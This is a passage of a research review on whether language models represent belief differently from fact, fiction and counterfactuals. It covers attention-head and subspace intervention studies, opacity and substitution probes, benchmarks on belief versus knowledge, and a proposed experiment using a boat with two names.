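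Wang and colleagues also strengthened the heads. They trained a small classifier to recognise whether a question was about a plain fact, a fact with a conflicting belief, or the belief itself, and amplified the heads that matched. This raised overall accuracy by 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B, compared with 3.1 points for a written hint about which answer to give. The gain was larger in Pythia-410M, at 15.3 points, although the researchers had not been able to isolate heads for belief in that model. Amplifying heads can evidently improve answers even when a model has no clearly separate mechanism for belief.

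Researchers could run the missing control with a film. The text could say "In the film, the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles" and continue with either "In the film, the final is held in" or "In reality, the final is held in". They could then remove the heads they found using James's belief. If removing the first head prevented the model from giving the film's city, the model would be using that head for fiction as well as belief. If removing the other three made the model give Los Angeles as the real location, it would be using those heads to keep facts separate from any conflicting statement in the text, not just from other people's beliefs.

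## Whether models respect the inferences that set belief apart

A model has to retrieve a city to complete "In the film, the final is held in", just as it retrieves a colour in the cup passages. Formal semantics separates belief from other contexts by the inferences a sentence allows, which retrieval does not test. Suppose a fishing boat has two names, Marlin and Kestrel, and Anna thinks they refer to two different boats.

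| The text says | Is Marlin blue now? | Can "Kestrel" replace "Marlin"? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna knows that Marlin is blue | yes | no |
| Anna believes that Marlin is blue | the text doesn't say | no |
| Yesterday Marlin was blue | the text doesn't say | yes |
| If Ben had painted it, Marlin would be blue | the text doesn't say | yes |

In every row, Marlin is blue in the context that the text describes. A model could therefore retrieve all four colours with the same router and still draw different conclusions from them. It could also treat the rows alike in every respect and get the other columns wrong. The transfer between contexts that Steele and colleagues found concerns only retrieval.

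### Reporting a colour and drawing a conclusion from it

One of their experiments does involve an inference. In the sorting task, blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things go to Ben. Swapping the colour subspace in Qwen2.5-3B changed the colour the model reported but never the recipient, so the model would describe a blue cup as red and still assign it to Anna.

The subspaces for the colour and the recipient point in largely different directions, with an average cosine between them of 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon3-3B, where the separation was less clean. Pythia-2.8b could not apply the rule. Each success rate for the swaps in Qwen comes from a single training run.

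The result in Qwen may only reflect when the model works out the recipient. If it does so as soon as it has read both the rule and the colour, the recipient subspace could already hold "Anna" or "Ben", and changing the colour would come too late to affect it. Even so, the experiment shows that a subspace can fully control the colour a model reports without affecting a conclusion that depends on that colour. The transfer tests between contexts measured only reported colours, so they don't show whether the model reasons from a believed colour as it does from a painted one.

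It should not always do so. Suppose Carol sorts cups by this rule and believes that a red cup is blue. She will give it to Anna. If the cup is blue only in a painting, Carol will go by its real colour and give it to Ben. A model could retrieve "blue" in the same way in both cases, but its answers would still need to reflect that people act on their beliefs, not on a cup's colour in a painting. The sorting passages cannot test this, because each gives an object only one colour.

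### Swapping two expressions for one thing

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether two early language models, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, represent opacity. They trained a probe on pairs of sentences that differ only in how they refer to the same thing. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" count as equivalent, but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" do not, because she may not know that Gagarin went to space.

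The probe classified every pair correctly, but it only had to detect a verb such as "wants". So the researchers joined the two kinds of sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed one half. Both verbs now appeared in every sentence, so the probe had to identify which verb governed the change. Its accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT, against 50% for guessing, and it labelled most pairs equivalent.

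Wu and colleagues connect this failure to the way an expression's meaning can depend on its context. If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" had the same meaning everywhere, swapping one for the other could never change what a sentence means. A language with opaque contexts must therefore let some meanings vary with context. To test whether this makes a language harder to learn, they trained a small GPT-2-style model on an artificial language of logical formulas. A probe could tell whether two formulas had the same truth value 98.8% of the time. When they changed the language so that some uses of "not" reversed the meaning of symbols elsewhere in the formula, accuracy fell to 79.9%. Context-dependent meanings were harder for the model to learn, but it did learn something about them.

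The test on English provides little evidence about whether belief is special. Every opaque sentence used an attitude verb such as "want", and the researchers left out counterfactuals. They also replaced names with descriptions, which can change whether a sentence is true after "yesterday" too. "She wants to meet the first person in space" also has a de re reading, on which it is true if she wants to meet Gagarin under any description. The researchers expect that untrained people would often call such pairs equivalent.

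A later paper, *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024), reports that a model accepted that if Mary taught her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16, she taught him that 7 + 9 = √256. The paper attributes the error to the architecture, arguing that neural networks deal only with what expressions refer to. One wrong answer cannot support such a general claim. A transformer also receives different tokens for "16" and "√256", so it has the information it needs to treat them differently.

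Nobody appears to have published a controlled substitution test on newer models, or a test of whether they separate de re from de dicto readings. GPT-2-XL has only 1.5 billion parameters, so its failure is weak evidence about what current models can do. Asking a current model about Lois Lane would not be a good test either, because many philosophy texts discuss her and the model could repeat the standard answer from them.

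### Knowledge, belief and the urge to correct

Researchers have tested whether more recent models distinguish knowledge from belief. In an example from Wang and colleagues, James wrongly believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A model can make two opposite errors. It may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, as if James knew it, or "New Jersey" when asked where James believes it is. They report such errors in GPT, Gemini and Claude models as well as in smaller open-weight ones.

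Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) studied these distinctions in *Belief in the Machine* with KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that the claim is a myth instead of answering "10%".

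The journal version, published in November 2025, covers 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the average drop in performance when a belief was false instead of true:

| Whose belief | Models from before GPT-4o | GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe that…" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| "Mary believes that…" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

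The later models had almost no trouble with Mary's false beliefs but did much worse with the user's. The more likely reason is that they treat a user's mistake as something to correct. A failure to understand belief cannot easily explain the difference, because "believe" means the same in both rows.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) support this explanation with results from ten newer open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. Their questions have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the right answer is always yes. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points lower when X was *true*. We would expect this if the models were checking the user's opinion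 against the facts, since doubting a truth is also a mistake.

Much of the models' written reasoning did check the facts. On false claims, answers that followed such reasoning were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. The researchers then added an instruction about fact-checking to the prompt, which changed accuracy on false claims as follows:

| The user's words | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
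|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

One instruction therefore removed much of the problem, which suggests that the models can report a user's belief but often answer a different question. Changing the models' internals worked less well. Reducing attention from the answer to the claim raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% in Llama-3.1-8B and barely affected the model's ability to say whether the claim was true. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

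These experiments compare beliefs with facts, so they have the same gap as many of the studies of attention heads. A user could also write "My novel says that humans use only 10% of their brains. What fraction does my novel say they use?" If models corrected the novel as often as they correct the user's belief, the problem would not be specific to belief.

According to the *Belief in the Machine* leaderboard, models also "lack a robust understanding of the factive nature of knowledge", the principle that only truths can be known. Familiar falsehoods are a poor way to test this. Suppose a text says that James knows humans use only 10% of their brains, and a model denies that humans use only 10%. The model may be rejecting the statement that James knows this, which is the right response if nobody can know a falsehood.

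Tests can avoid this problem by using invented facts. A model told that Anna knows the boat Marlin is blue should conclude that the boat is blue, but a model told only that she believes it should answer that the colour is unknown. A harder version uses "Anna doesn't know that Marlin is blue", which still conveys that the boat is blue.

"Thinks" can also suggest more than its standard definition in formal semantics implies. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott and colleagues gave 41 open-weight models 192 short passages. In a typical passage, someone moves John's book from a box to a basket, and John either sees this or doesn't. Only 14 of the models responded reliably to what the character had seen. The best models were right about 75% of the time, compared with 83% for people.

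Some passages ended "John thinks the book is in the", and others "John looks for the book in the". Both models and people favoured the old location more after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the effect in people was close to the average across models. Hintikka's clause does not predict this, because a belief can be true. But a speaker who takes something for granted can say "John knows", so choosing "thinks" may hint that John is wrong. Models could learn this hint from ordinary text without a separate mechanism for belief. Trott and colleagues did not test whether "In the photo, the book is in the" has the same effect.

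### A test with two names for one boat

The boat with two names could supply the missing experiment. Each passage would state that Marlin and Kestrel are one boat and that Marlin is blue in some context, then ask whether Kestrel must be blue in that context too. The passages would come in pairs that differ in whether someone thinks there is one boat or two:

| Context | One-boat version | Two-boat version |
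|---|---|---|
| Belief | Anna knows they are one boat: allow the swap | Anna thinks they are two: block it |
| Painting | The artist knew and painted one boat: allow | The artist painted two boats, only Marlin in blue: block |
| Yesterday | Anna knows they are one boat: allow | Anna thinks they are two: allow |
| Supposition | Anna knows they are one boat: allow | Anna thinks they are two: allow |

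Anna's mistake has no bearing on what colour the boat was yesterday or would be under an ordinary supposition. Mentioning it there checks that the model does not block a swap merely because a text describes someone's ignorance. For each context, researchers could calculate

$$B = P(\text{allow} \mid \text{one boat}) - P(\text{allow} \mid \text{two boats})$$

This score should be close to 1 for belief and painting, and close to 0 for yesterday and supposition, where the model should allow nearly every swap. A model that blocks every swap after "believes" would score 0 on belief because it ignores what Anna knows.

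Philosophers such as Salmon would say that Anna believes that Kestrel is blue, so the right answer is open to dispute. Researchers could compare the model with people who read the same passages, and add questions about what Anna will do. If she wants to leave on a blue boat and hears that Kestrel is about to sail, everyone can agree that her belief about Marlin gives her no reason to board Kestrel. The model should also accept the de re report that there is a boat Anna believes to be blue, whatever she calls it.

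The task requires the model to have information about the boat that Anna doesn't have. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that instruction-tuned models below about 7 billion parameters fail questions about one character's view of another's false belief, so small models may fail this task too. A larger instruction-tuned open-weight model would be a better choice.

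If the model passes, researchers could use DAS to look for a subspace that blocks the swap. They would have to make sure that it doesn't just carry the word "no". One way is to reverse the question in the donor text:

- **Recipient:** Anna knows that Marlin and Kestrel are one boat and believes that Marlin is blue. Must she think that Kestrel is blue? (Yes.)
- **Donor:** Ben thinks that Rex and Bruno, two names for one dog, are two dogs. He believes that Rex is brown. Could he think that Bruno isn't? (Yes.)

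Both answers are "yes", so copying the answer would change nothing. If the copied directions instead encode that the two names are not interchangeable, the recipient's answer should change to "no". Removing the subspace should have the opposite effect, making the model treat the names as interchangeable even when Anna thinks there are two boats. The model should still be able to identify the colour she believes Marlin to be.

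The researchers would then apply the subspace for belief to paintings, and the one for paintings to belief. They should include a harbour database with separate records for Marlin and Kestrel, since a database can list one boat as two without having a mind. They can calculate a transfer index for these contexts, but not for statements about yesterday or ordinary suppositions. The model should never block a swap of names there, so there is no normal effect to serve as a ceiling, and they can only count how often the copied directions make the model block one.

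| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The belief subspace works for belief but not for paintings or the database | A separate mechanism for belief |
| It works for belief, paintings and the database, but not for yesterday or suppositions | A boundary around representation in general |
| It blocks swaps in every context | One operation for blocking swaps, which the model normally uses only in some contexts |
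| The model fails the behavioural check | No conclusion about the mechanism |

Researchers would need to test the first result with paraphrases to rule out differences in wording. They would also need to test hope and desire to see whether the mechanism handles only belief or attitudes in general.

Fauconnier's Access Principle needs a different test because it concerns where we look for the thing a phrase describes. "Yesterday the boat by the pier was blue" can be about the boat that is there now or the one that was there yesterday. Sentences about beliefs, paintings and suppositions are ambiguous in the same way. Researchers could write passages in which the two readings lead to different colours, use an earlier sentence to make one reading clear, and train a subspace to switch the model to the other. They could then compute a transfer index for all four contexts. Fauconnier's theory predicts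 high transfer throughout, whereas if belief has a special status, transfer should be poor only to and from belief.

The two tests could give different results. A model might use the same operation in every context to find the boat that a description picks out, but separately track who or what represents one boat as two. Fauconnier would then be right about descriptions, but the evidence from names would still separate beliefs and paintings from times such as yesterday.
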